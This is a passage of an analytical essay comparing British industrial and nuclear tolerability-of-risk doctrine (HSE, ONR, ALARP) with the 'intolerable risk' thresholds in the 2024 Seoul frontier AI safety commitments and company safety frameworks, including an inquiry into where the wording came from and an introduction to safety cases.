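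The mistake can also make a target too strict. Suppose an accident expected once in 1,000 years would kill whichever one of five operators was on duty. If they share the shifts equally, each has a risk of 1 in 5,000 per year. An engineer who compared the accident's frequency with the individual limit would overstate each operator's risk fivefold, and might specify an expensive safety system for that reason alone. Stanley and colleagues have also seen companies divide the individual limit by the number of people exposed, although a person's right to protection does not depend on that number.

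HSE can reply that it never meant its figures for this purpose. An older HSE web page, *Expert guidance on risk management*, says the 2001 document is "not a guide to making a risk assessment". That is a reasonable defence of the individual limits, which HSE defined clearly, but it is less convincing for accidents that kill several people, where the 2001 document provides a single point and leaves others to draw the curve. Stanley and colleagues note that chemical sites that set their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's, so in practice industry has to treat the figures as more than an account of how HSE thinks.

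The limits also look more precise than the estimates compared with them. An estimated risk to the public of 1 in 100,000 is in the middle of the tolerable region on a logarithmic scale. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the real risk could be at either limit. In 1988 HSE put the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about 1 in 1,000,000 per year, then widened this to anything up to 1 in 100,000 to allow for factors it could not quantify.

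HSE thought that many critics of risk assessment misunderstood how assessors work. ONR answers them more practically, by applying the targets alongside standards of good engineering and expecting an analysis to reveal a plant's weaknesses as well as produce a number. A rough estimate can be good enough to find weaknesses, since it may show which of two designs is safer even if both figures are too low. But it cannot show whether a risk close to a limit is above or below it.

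A more basic objection is that the risks people already run do not show what they ought to tolerate. Miners may have accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of death because they needed the wages, but someone living beside a reactor is not paid to take the risk. The comparison can also exaggerate the nuclear risk by counting all deaths as equal. HSE estimated that people who die from radiation typically lose about 15 years of life, compared with 35 for those who die in accidents.

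HSE accepted that two risks of the same size need not mean the same thing to everyone. It defended its comparisons by saying that they only inform a judgement, and that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. This is a good answer if Parliament and the public make that judgement. For Canvey, ministers made a decision and Parliament discussed it. There is less evidence that the public endorsed the individual limits, and it consists mainly of two inquiries and some consultations.

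Finally, operators may treat the lower limit as a target. HSE encouraged this in 2001 by writing that its procedures should drive risks into the broadly acceptable region or close to it. ONR's name for the corresponding figures, "Basic Safety Objectives", probably encouraged it further, because an objective sounds like something one has to reach. Some operators might then pay for reductions that the law does not require, and others might stop looking for practicable improvements once they had met the objective, although ONR warned in 2024 that the objectives were "not a green light" to do so.

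### ONR's 2026 revision

In its draft Safety Assessment Principles, ONR (2026) proposes replacing the objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels". The levels indicate where inspectors should concentrate, and an inspector who finds that a site meets one should not ask for further improvements. ONR states that the levels are not targets for operators, who may choose their own measures.

The draft also raises several of the figures, which are doses of radiation in millisieverts (mSv):

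| Dose | Objective in 2014 | Focus level in 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who does not work with radiation, per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Person off the site, per year | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Person on the site, after a fault | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Person off the site, after a fault | 0.01 | 0.1 |

ONR based the yearly off-site figure on potential doses around existing sites and modern designs, and on how accurately such small doses can be measured. The new level is low compared with everyday doses. HSE estimated in 1992 that the average person received about 2 mSv a year from natural sources, and that 25 hours in a jet aircraft gave about 0.1 mSv.

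It is nevertheless a real change to the lower boundary. HSE's 1992 estimate was that each millisievert adds 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of fatal cancer. At that rate, the old objective of 0.02 mSv corresponds to

0.02 × 5/100,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is exactly HSE's lower limit. The new level of 0.1 mSv corresponds to 5 in 1,000,000. Inspectors would therefore stop asking for improvements at a risk five times higher than before, though still twenty times below the upper limit for the public.

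The operator's legal duty would not change, but with less pressure from inspectors, a breach at these low doses would be less likely to be discovered. The loss of safety may be small if operators have been spending large sums to remove doses that nobody can measure reliably. ONR's consultation paper doesn't estimate how much they spend or how many people receive doses between the old and new levels, so it is hard to tell whether the change is worthwhile.

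By early December 2026 ONR had not published the final version. The new figures may not last long, because ONR intends to update its risk framework again when a government panel on tolerability reports. HSE is also reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors on judging whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which have had only minor updates, in 2003. HSE had not announced a result when it last updated its page on the guidelines, on 30 June 2025.

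## What "intolerable" means in each system

HSE uses "intolerable" for the risk that remains after the operator's controls are in place. The Seoul signatories used the word for the risk a model would pose without adequate safeguards. An AI company can therefore release a model that has crossed its threshold and still keep its commitment, provided the safeguards are good enough. The operator of a plant in HSE's top region cannot cite its existing safeguards to justify the risk, because the risk estimate already includes them.

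### Commitments I to V

Commitment I in AGORA's copy of the Seoul text requires a company to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse.

Under commitment II, the company has to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. It should also explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. Under commitment III, it describes the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

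Commitment IV applies once risks "meet or exceed" a threshold. The company may go ahead only if it judges that the residual risks would stay below the threshold. Under commitment V, the company keeps investing in its ability to do all of this and identifies further safeguards "as needed" to stay below the thresholds.

These clauses fit together well if the threshold is an estimate of risk. Suppose a company chooses a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that its model contributes to an attack killing 50 people. It estimates the risk without safeguards, adds safeguards, and compares the remaining risk with the same figure.

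They fit less well if the threshold is a capability, which the signatories also allowed. Suppose the threshold is the ability to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A filter that blocks dangerous requests lowers the chance that anyone gets this help, but the model behind it is as capable as before. A residual risk and an ability are different kinds of thing, so nobody can check whether one is "below" the other.

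Commitment IV can be read as using a capability to represent a level of risk, namely the risk from an unprotected model that has it. Residual risk would then only have to be lower than that. This requirement is very weak, since a filter that stopped one attack in ten would satisfy it. The word "adequately" in commitment II suggests that the signatories meant something stronger, but they did not define the word. A company that uses capability thresholds therefore has to set a second standard itself for how much risk may remain.

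### The two upper limits compared

Commitment IV nevertheless has nearly the same structure as HSE's 2001 policy, which ruled out an activity in the top region unless the operator could modify it enough to bring the risk into a lower one. HSE wrote in 1992 that employers had to meet certain basic standards "at all costs", even if this put them out of business. The Seoul signatories likewise made no exception for a model that would be expensive to abandon.

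How close a risk is to the limit matters in both systems, but in Britain it affects what the operator has to do. HSE's withdrawn circular for major chemical sites called for deeper analysis as the risk approached the limit, and operators also had to spend more for the same reduction in risk. At Seoul, companies promised to monitor how close they were to the limit, but not to do more as they approached it, unless they needed further safeguards to stay below it.

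Under the circular, HSE's inspectors first checked that a site followed good practice, meaning that it had the standard precautions in place, and only then sorted the residual risk into one of the three regions. A tank of chlorine would not be an intolerable risk just because it could kill hundreds of people.

The closest British equivalent of a capability threshold is probably the quantity of a dangerous substance that puts a site in the top tier of the COMAH regulations. The operator then has to show in a safety report that it has taken all necessary measures to prevent a major accident. The quantity determines how much the operator has to prove, but doesn't indicate how well it runs the site. A capability threshold serves much the same purpose, but British regulators do not describe a large stock of chlorine as an intolerable risk "unless adequately mitigated".

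HSE's exposure limits for carcinogens relied on dose as "a necessary surrogate for risk". They apply to what a worker breathes after ventilation has reduced the exposure. A model's capabilities are also a surrogate for risk, but they indicate the harm it could do before safeguards are applied. Companies testing for dangerous capabilities usually try to bring out everything the model can do, and METR found plans for this in seven of the twelve published frameworks.

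HSE's principles are stricter than the Seoul text in one respect. HSE held that society regards some risks as unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because the consequences are too extreme. An operator could not make such a risk acceptable with safeguards that only reduced the probability of an accident. Under the Seoul commitments, a company with adequate safeguards can always go ahead. But HSE must have meant the principle to apply narrowly, since it licensed nuclear reactors.

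### How the companies word their thresholds

The word "intolerable" seems to have had little influence on the frameworks that companies wrote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, does not use it. It is also absent from the general descriptions of thresholds that METR quoted from nine companies' frameworks in December 2025. Six of the nine used this wording:

| Company | Name of the threshold | What reaching it means |
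|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" capability | No deployment until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Level" | Without safeguards, the model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" |
| Meta | "Critical risk threshold" | Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft | "Low, medium, high, or critical" risk level | The level informs the choice of safeguards |
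| Amazon | "Critical Capability Threshold" | The model "could cause severe public safety risks" |
| G42 | "Capability threshold" | The model "requires substantially enhanced safeguards" |

Most of these thresholds mark the point at which a company must add safeguards. This fits the phrase "unless adequately mitigated" but differs from HSE's upper limit. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas of capability, requires safeguards before deployment for a model with a "High" capability, and during development as well for one with a "Critical" capability. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its work on the most serious risks.

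Some companies come closer to describing a risk. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the definition that METR quotes has no figure for likelihood or severity. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons does indicate severity, since it covers weapons whose effects could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It also describes possible users of the model, such as a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, but does not specify how likely an attack with such weapons would have to be.

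Companies also need the second standard, for the risk that remains. OpenAI's is "sufficiently minimized". Anthropic's standard was closer to HSE's language in the previous major version of its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in which the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version had already committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

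Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It now publishes an assessment of the "remaining absolute risk" after safeguards and explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. This is a large departure from the British scheme, because Anthropic sets no fixed level of risk above which benefits stop counting. Commitment IV does not mention benefits, so the new policy is hard to reconcile with the commitment's plain wording.

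*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The relevant part of the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, as its policy allows. In August it had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

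At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and an outside review of its risk reports. These measures could be valuable, but none of them involves stopping. An operator who found that an industrial plant had reached the limit of tolerability with its existing controls in place would have to reduce the risk or stop.

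### A dangerous model with strong safeguards

Suppose a model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon. The company screens requests, exempts only trusted users, pays outsiders to find weaknesses and protects the weights from theft, which are roughly the measures Anthropic plans for such a model. Under the Seoul commitments, the model has crossed a threshold, but the company may release it if the remaining risk is low enough.

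HSE's method would require an estimate of how often an attack would succeed despite the safeguards. With invented figures, suppose that releasing the model unprotected would lead to one attack killing 50 or more people every 100 years on average, and that the safeguards would stop 99 in 100 of these attacks. The remaining frequency is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year.

This is half HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for a major industrial site. HSE designed that limit for chemical plants, but if we apply it here, the risk is tolerable as long as the company has also done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. If the safeguards stopped only 90 in 100 attacks, the frequency would be 1 in 1,000 per year and the risk would be intolerable.

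Both systems therefore allow a company to release a dangerous model with good safeguards. With the weaker safeguards, HSE's limit rules out release, whereas a Seoul signatory with a capability threshold could release the model if it considered the safeguards adequate. In practice, nobody may know whether the safeguards stop 90 attacks in 100 or 99. HSE sometimes responded to that kind of uncertainty by giving more weight to the consequences than to the likelihood, which would count heavily against release if the worst case were a pandemic.

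### A cheap safeguard left unused

Suppose a model is just under every threshold, and the company has not switched on a filter that would make the model somewhat safer at almost no cost.

Commitment IV does not apply, because the model has not reached a threshold. Commitment V calls for additional safeguards only where the company needs them to stay below the threshold, so a company that is confident of staying below it may leave the filter off.

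However, in the opening paragraphs of the Seoul text, the signatories also promised to follow "current best practices", whatever the level of risk. Their list includes testing models for severe threats, investing in cybersecurity and encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, but not filters for dangerous requests. So if the unused safeguard were a scheme for reporting vulnerabilities, the company would already have promised something like it.

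An operator under the British duty would have to switch the filter on. It could hardly answer the question "Why have I not done it?" by pleading grossly disproportionate cost, because the filter costs almost nothing. The answer would be much the same at a lower level of risk, since HSE's circular asked operators at least to consider "obvious and cheap measures" even in the broadly acceptable region.

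HSE's upper limit marks the highest risk that people should have to tolerate, while an AI company's capability threshold marks the point at which it starts to need special safeguards. A model just below that threshold might pose very little risk, or quite a lot if millions of people use it, but the company has not promised to find out which and then reduce the risk as far as it reasonably can.

Anthropic has gone a little further than the Seoul text here. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to do so, though it would not necessarily delay a model. This promise resembles HSE's reliance on good practice. It would help with the unused filter only if a competitor had switched on something similar.

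### An old plant that society needs

The last case is an old chemical plant that supplies the chlorine for a region's drinking water. Suppose the plant exposes its nearest neighbours to a 1 in 5,000 chance of death each year, twice HSE's limit for the public.

The region's need for water would not make this risk acceptable. The operator would have to reduce it, perhaps by storing less chlorine or running the plant at lower pressure. In 1992 HSE described a similar approach to old nuclear reactors that fell short of modern standards, a less serious problem than exceeding the upper limit. The operator had to justify keeping the reactor running and make all reasonably practicable improvements, which could include limits on temperature or pressure. Eventually the improvements would cost more than the operator was willing to pay, and the reactor would close.

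If nothing could bring the risk below the limit in time, the operator would need one of HSE's "exceptional reasons" for keeping the plant open. HSE did not define these in its account of the three regions, but a remark in the 1992 document suggests what might count. HSE thought that no benefit would persuade people to accept the consequences of a major disaster that was certain to occur, except "avoiding some even greater misfortune". By that standard, preventing an outbreak of disease after the water supply failed would be a much better reason than saving jobs. Even then, HSE would probably want a plan and a deadline, as ONR does for old nuclear stores.

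HSE was more lenient about accidents that could kill many people at once. In the COMAH circular it called the top region for societal risk "uncomfortably high", and its policy was not to enforce reductions when that risk was the only problem. Operators were to adopt low-cost or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and larger improvements could wait until they replaced the plant. A plant where an accident could kill hundreds might therefore stay open for years if no single neighbour faced an intolerable risk. The severe risks in AI frameworks are mostly of this kind, so the policy, though since withdrawn, is a good reason not to assume that HSE treated its upper limit as absolute.

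The closest AI equivalent would be a model that hospitals and power companies depend on, and that its developer discovers after release is above a threshold. The Seoul text has no exception for models that society needs. Read literally, it is stricter than HSE's scheme and requires the company to add effective safeguards or stop deploying the model.

The signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, which would have little point if they could ignore the results after release. It therefore seems strained for a company to argue that commitment IV covers only decisions to "further develop and deploy" models, and so does not require it to shut down an existing service. If the company has published the weights, however, it cannot withdraw them, and people who have downloaded the model can go on using it. Its position is then rather like that of ONR's operators, who cannot make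 an old nuclear store safe by switching it off.

The signatories also said that their approaches might evolve, provided they explained the changes publicly. A company could therefore change its framework, whereas a British operator would have to ask for an exception. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in 2026, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued. It said that developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and those who paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

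This argument is about avoiding a greater misfortune, and it might be correct. But the chlorine plant's exception would last only until the operator could reduce the risk, whereas Anthropic's could last as long as its competitors carried on. Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. It also promises to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

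## The evidence on where the Seoul wording came from

No drafter, official or negotiator appears to have explained publicly why the Seoul commitments call a risk "intolerable". The case for a British origin is therefore circumstantial. Step by step, it runs:

1. British officials helped to write the commitments.
2. British safety regulators already used "intolerable" for risks above an upper limit.
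3. The word does the same job in both places.
4. No other source explains the choice of word as well.
5. The drafters therefore probably took it, directly or indirectly, from the British scheme.

British officials helped write the Seoul text, and HSE had been calling risks intolerable for decades. But the text's use of "intolerable" only partly matches HSE's, which refers to the risk that remains after safeguards, and the word could have come from several other places. There is good evidence that parts of the British doctrine had reached AI policy before the summit, but much less evidence that they explain the choice of this word.

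### British guidance and company policies

The closest official forerunner of the commitments is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of safety practices for AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 27 October, five days before the Bletchley summit. DSIT advised companies to set "risk thresholds" in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, then reassess the residual risk and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Commitments II to IV follow much the same sequence. The Seoul text also shares DSIT's ideas that thresholds should be specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model has crossed one, and that companies should consult governments when setting them.

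DSIT described the limit itself in terms of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" risk. Its chapter on thresholds does not use "intolerable" or name HSE or ONR, but it does include part of the British doctrine. DSIT suggested that companies might adopt criteria for accepting a risk, "as is standard in many other contexts", and gave the example of accepting a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable".

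Whoever wrote DSIT's example knew the phrase but may not have known the HSE scheme around it. In that scheme, a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be too high to accept. DSIT mentioned neither such an upper limit nor the gross disproportion test in the example. It had gathered its practices from companies, academics and civil society, so the example may have come from outside government.

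Before Seoul, Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies of their own in 2023, and Google DeepMind had in May 2024. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls the promises in such policies "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. The reasoning of the Seoul text is closer to this than to HSE's triangle.

Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, standards for handling dangerous biological materials. A laboratory chooses its level mainly by how dangerous the organism is, and the level determines the precautions. A capability threshold works the same way. The biosafety levels therefore explain why the Seoul signatories applied their thresholds to a model's danger before safeguards, which HSE's scheme does not explain.

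OpenAI's policy was closer to HSE's approach. It graded models from "low" to "critical" after taking safeguards into account, and ruled out deploying any model that still scored above "medium". Google DeepMind wrote of capability levels at which models "may pose severe risks". Anthropic had written of capabilities that would raise risk "past an unacceptable threshold", a passage that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes.

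### HSE's limit in an AI paper before Seoul

HSE's figures appeared in the AI literature about ten weeks before the summit. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's policy with DSIT's guidance in *Responsible Scaling*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They thought thresholds such as a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse were too vague to verify, and proposed numerical limits on societal risk instead.

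They took these limits from a survey of other industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, the highest tolerated frequencies ran from 1 in 10,000 per year down to 1 in 10 billion. The most lenient figure was one that they attributed to HSE in 1991, and they added that HSE had later made it ten times stricter. Both figures fit the two British lines for large accidents, the advisory committee's and the one from HSE's 2001 criterion:

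0.1/1,000 = 1/10,000 and 0.01/1,000 = 1/100,000.

The paper also uses "broadly acceptable", HSE's name for its bottom region, for limits generally a hundred times lower. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested that Anthropic's fourth safety level should begin within the range of maximum limits, and its third level a hundred times lower.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues changed the function of HSE's limit by specifying that their thresholds applied to risk before mitigation, not after it. The Seoul signatories did something similar when they wrote "unless adequately mitigated". If the drafters encountered HSE's ideas through papers like this one, that would explain how a British term could have acquired a different use.

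The paper's word for the upper limit is "maximum", and there is no evidence that the Seoul drafters read it. The paper recommended that a body such as DSIT should eventually standardise the thresholds, so it was presumably meant for officials to read. A simpler explanation for the change of function is that the paper was fitting numbers to Anthropic's existing levels.

### The week of the summit

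An international panel under Yoshua Bengio published an interim scientific report the week before Seoul. The summit's hosts intended it to inform the discussions, according to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. The British AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat. If the officials preparing for Seoul had commonly used HSE's vocabulary, the report would have been a natural place for it.

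In the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the panel's chapter on risk management describes the companies' safeguards as "meant to keep risks to an acceptable level". The panel approves of nuclear regulation because it lets a public body define how much risk is acceptable, and gives the example of a cap of one in a million on the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant. The chapter does not mention HSE or ALARP, and the AI framework it singles out is American.

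The companies' commitments followed on 21 May and the ministers' statement on 22 May. The two texts have rather similar sentences on thresholds, but AGORA's copy of the commitments has "intolerable" where the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement has "severe". The ministers used "severe" for both the kind of risk and the point at which it becomes too much.

| Date | Document | Words for the upper limit | HSE, ONR or ALARP |
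|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | "unacceptable" | None |
| October 2023 | UK government guidance | "acceptable", "unacceptable" | ALARP, as an example |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | "high", "critical" | None |
| March 2024 | Anderson-Samways and colleagues | "maximum" | HSE's limit for large accidents |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | "critical", "severe" | None |
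| May 2024 | UK government interim report, risk management chapter | "acceptable level" | None |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | "intolerable" | None |
| 22 May 2024 | Ministerial statement | "severe" | None |

Of these, only the commitments use "intolerable" for the limit. The ministers' text from the second day of the summit does not, although the same two governments hosted both days. That would be odd if British officials had regarded "intolerable" as a technical term with a settled meaning. But 27 countries and the European Union had to agree on the ministers' text, and any of them might have objected to the word.

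In the UK government's closing release, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, suggested a different reason for the change. She said that companies were setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out where risks "become severe". A company that promises to stop at some point needs a word for a risk it will not take, whereas governments that had promised only to identify dangerous levels of risk could simply describe them. On this view, "intolerable" suited the companies' promise whether or not anyone had HSE in mind.

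### Who wrote the commitments

In the UK government's opening release, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, described the commitments as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two host governments. British officials therefore helped write them, but so did Korean officials and the staff of sixteen companies. Nobody has said who drafted commitment II.

If a DSIT official drafted the Seoul wording, that would not settle whether it came from the tolerability-of-risk doctrine. DSIT is a different part of government from HSE, and in October 2023 it had used "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Even an official who had consulted the safety regulators might have chosen "unacceptable", which HSE and ONR also use.

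The release names three precedents for the commitments: the Bletchley agreements, American companies' 2023 promises to the White House, and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. It does not mention industrial safety. It quotes more than twenty people from companies, universities and research groups, including Anna Makanju of OpenAI, who compared the commitments to OpenAI's own framework. None of them explained "intolerable", and the Seoul agreements do not explain the origin of the wording. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that DSIT, when asked whether voluntary promises were enough, replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

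The text shows where the drafters copied from other documents. Its definition of "frontier AI" is almost word for word the one DSIT used in October 2023. The drafters added "or systems" after "models" and changed "today's most advanced models" to "the most advanced models". Koessler and colleagues noticed the second change and took it to mean that the frontier moves as models improve.

The list of best practices in the opening paragraphs came from somewhere else. It covers the same topics as the promises that leading companies had made in July 2023, such as protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The spelling also suggests that someone pasted American sentences into a British draft, because the text has "organisations" with an s but "incentivize" and "prioritize" with a z.

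These borrowings in other parts of the commitments are easy to recognise because long runs of words match, which is the strongest kind of textual evidence. The sentence containing "intolerable" has no comparable match. This does not rule out HSE as the source, since a drafter can take a single word without leaving such a trace.

### Other places the word could have come from

International standards are the most serious alternative to British doctrine as the source of the Seoul wording. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Engineers in many countries learn this vocabulary, and anyone who has learned it could write "intolerable" without having heard of HSE.

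Another standard, ISO/IEC 31010, is closer still. Koessler and colleagues reproduce a diagram from it that plots the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths, with the top area labelled "Intolerable region" and the bottom one "Broadly acceptable region". These labels are so close to HSE's that the diagram probably goes back to British practice. If it does, a drafter who took the word "intolerable" from this standard would have taken it indirectly from HSE, and the rival explanation would be a version of the British one.

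The American candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST uses "risk tolerance" for the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to pursue its objectives. That fits the Seoul arrangement, in which each company sets its own thresholds, better than HSE's scheme, in which HSE claims to judge what society as a whole will tolerate. NIST also advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable until they can manage those risks. Nine of the sixteen signatories were American and probably knew the framework well, and people used to the term "risk tolerance" could easily have come to write "intolerable".

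The European Union's AI Act is an unlikely source of "intolerable", but it might explain why the drafters avoided "unacceptable". Officials and commentators use "unacceptable risk" for the practices the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For high-risk systems, the Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". By May 2024, "unacceptable risk" therefore already had another meaning in AI policy, and companies that sell in Europe may not have wanted it in a text about biological weapons and cyberattacks. This could be why DSIT's "unacceptable" of October 2023 became "intolerable" at Seoul, but that is a guess, and nobody involved has given this reason.

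Finally, the drafters may simply have needed a strong adjective. They had used "severe" earlier in the sentence, and the obvious words for a risk one refuses to run are "unacceptable" and "intolerable".

This limits how much the word can show. Suppose that a drafter with HSE's scheme in mind would write "intolerable" half the time, since HSE uses both words, and that a drafter who had never heard of the scheme would do so a quarter of the time. The presence of the word then multiplies the odds of a British source by

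0.50/0.25 = 2.

Someone who had put the odds of a British source at 1 to 4 should now put them at 1 to 2, which still makes one less likely than not. The two percentages are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that would make the use of a common English word like "intolerable" decisive evidence.

### The Koessler paper

Koessler and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published their paper on 20 June 2024, a month after the summit, so it cannot be a source for the Seoul text. But it shows that some people close to the subject knew the British doctrine well. The paper gives ONR's two limits for a member of the public, traces ALARP to the 1974 Act and explains gross disproportion, citing HSE's 1992 and 2001 documents.

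They probably knew most of this before the summit, since a paper of this length takes more than a month to write. They thank more than thirty people, including three people who co-wrote the March paper with HSE's limit in it. They also thank Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, whose statement welcoming the commitments is in the UK government's release. So some people in this small community knew HSE's scheme, and at least one member was in touch with the British government about Seoul. Someone could easily have passed on a word that way, but there is no evidence that anyone at GovAI helped to draft the commitments.

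The paper also provides slight evidence against a British origin. It quotes the "intolerable" sentence in its introduction and describes HSE's scheme a few pages later, but does not connect the two. Its own summary of the two Seoul texts refers to thresholds above which risk would be "unacceptable". If the drafters had deliberately taken the term from HSE, the paper's authors were well placed to have heard about it and had good reason to mention it, because they were arguing that AI companies should learn from other industries. However, they were writing about what companies should do next, and may not have cared where the word came from.

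### Three kinds of descent, graded

The drafters may have deliberately borrowed the wording from HSE, but there is little evidence that they did. No drafter's account is available, and the text neither refers to HSE nor uses any of the doctrine's distinctive terms. The drafters may have removed those terms while negotiating with the companies, since a duty to keep reducing risk would have been expensive. Earlier drafts of commitment II would show whether that happened, but none is public.

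The Seoul wording more plausibly came from HSE indirectly, though the evidence is stronger for the ideas than for the word "intolerable". DSIT had suggested ALARP as a criterion in the same guidance that recommended risk thresholds and an assessment of residual risk. An AI policy paper had included HSE's limit for large accidents by March 2024, and an international standard had a diagram with an "Intolerable region". Each is a possible route from HSE to Seoul, but no evidence connects someone who knew the term to the person who wrote the Seoul sentence.

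The drafters may have chosen "intolerable" independently of the British doctrine, an explanation that fits the documents at least as well. Between September 2023 and May 2024, companies and officials used "unacceptable", "critical", "severe" and "intolerable" for much the same purpose, without saying why they preferred one to another. This suggests that they were probably not following a technical vocabulary. But the explanation rests partly on the lack of records, and new evidence, such as an email from a drafter, could overturn it.

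This evidence does not support reading most of the differences between the two systems as decisions to reject parts of the British doctrine. ALARP is a partial exception, because DSIT had used the phrase in its own guidance less than seven months before the summit. At least some of the people working on the commitments could therefore have known about it.

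## Safety cases in British industry and at the AI Security Institute

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The word "intolerable" in the Seoul commitments may or may not have come from British regulators, but AI researchers openly took the idea of safety cases from older industries, often citing British sources. In Britain, operators of hazardous sites use safety cases to show, among other things, that their risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Most AI safety cases use the same form of argument but don't try to show that risks are ALARP.

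### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a fire in a reactor at Windscale. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was part of a shift in which regulators began to set goals instead of detailed rules, leaving operators to decide how to meet the goals and explain why their methods were good enough. Operators were better placed to choose the methods, and written rules could fall behind in a fast-changing industry.

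Other industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and regulations made them compulsory in 1992. The railways adopted them after a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a train collision at Clapham Junction in 1988. High-rise housing followed most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

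*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that a nuclear operator cannot get a licence to build or run a plant until the regulator approves its safety case. The regulator often comments on early drafts. Good practice is to start the case while engineers are still designing the plant and to keep it up to date until the plant closes for good.

### A chemical site's argument taken apart

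Operators of the most hazardous chemical sites have to write a similar document, called a safety report. HSE treats the legal test for these reports, "all measures necessary", as equivalent to ALARP. Its withdrawn circular applied the test to each major accident separately.

Suppose a site stores chlorine near a town. The top claim is that the operator has taken all measures necessary, and four smaller claims support it:

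| Claim | Reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows what could go wrong | A systematic search would have found any serious accident | Records of what the site stores and where; maps of nearby people and hazardous sites; a list of possible accidents |
| The usual precautions are in place | Good practice reflects experience at similar sites | A comparison of the plant with current codes and standards |
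| Nobody faces an intolerable risk | A few representative accidents can stand for the rest | Estimates of how often each would happen, how far the gas would spread and how many people it would kill |
| Nothing more is reasonably practicable | The operator can justify leaving out every further measure | A list of possible measures, with the reason for rejecting each |

A safety case can have sound evidence but weak reasoning. HSE described operators who listed every major accident but analysed only a representative selection in detail. If they left out a release caused by a fire at a neighbouring factory, their conclusion could be wrong even if every calculation was correct.

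The fourth claim goes beyond the others because it concerns things the operator has not done. Supporting only the first three would show that the site follows normal practice and that its risks are below the upper limit, but the 1974 Act requires more.

### What AI safety cases claim

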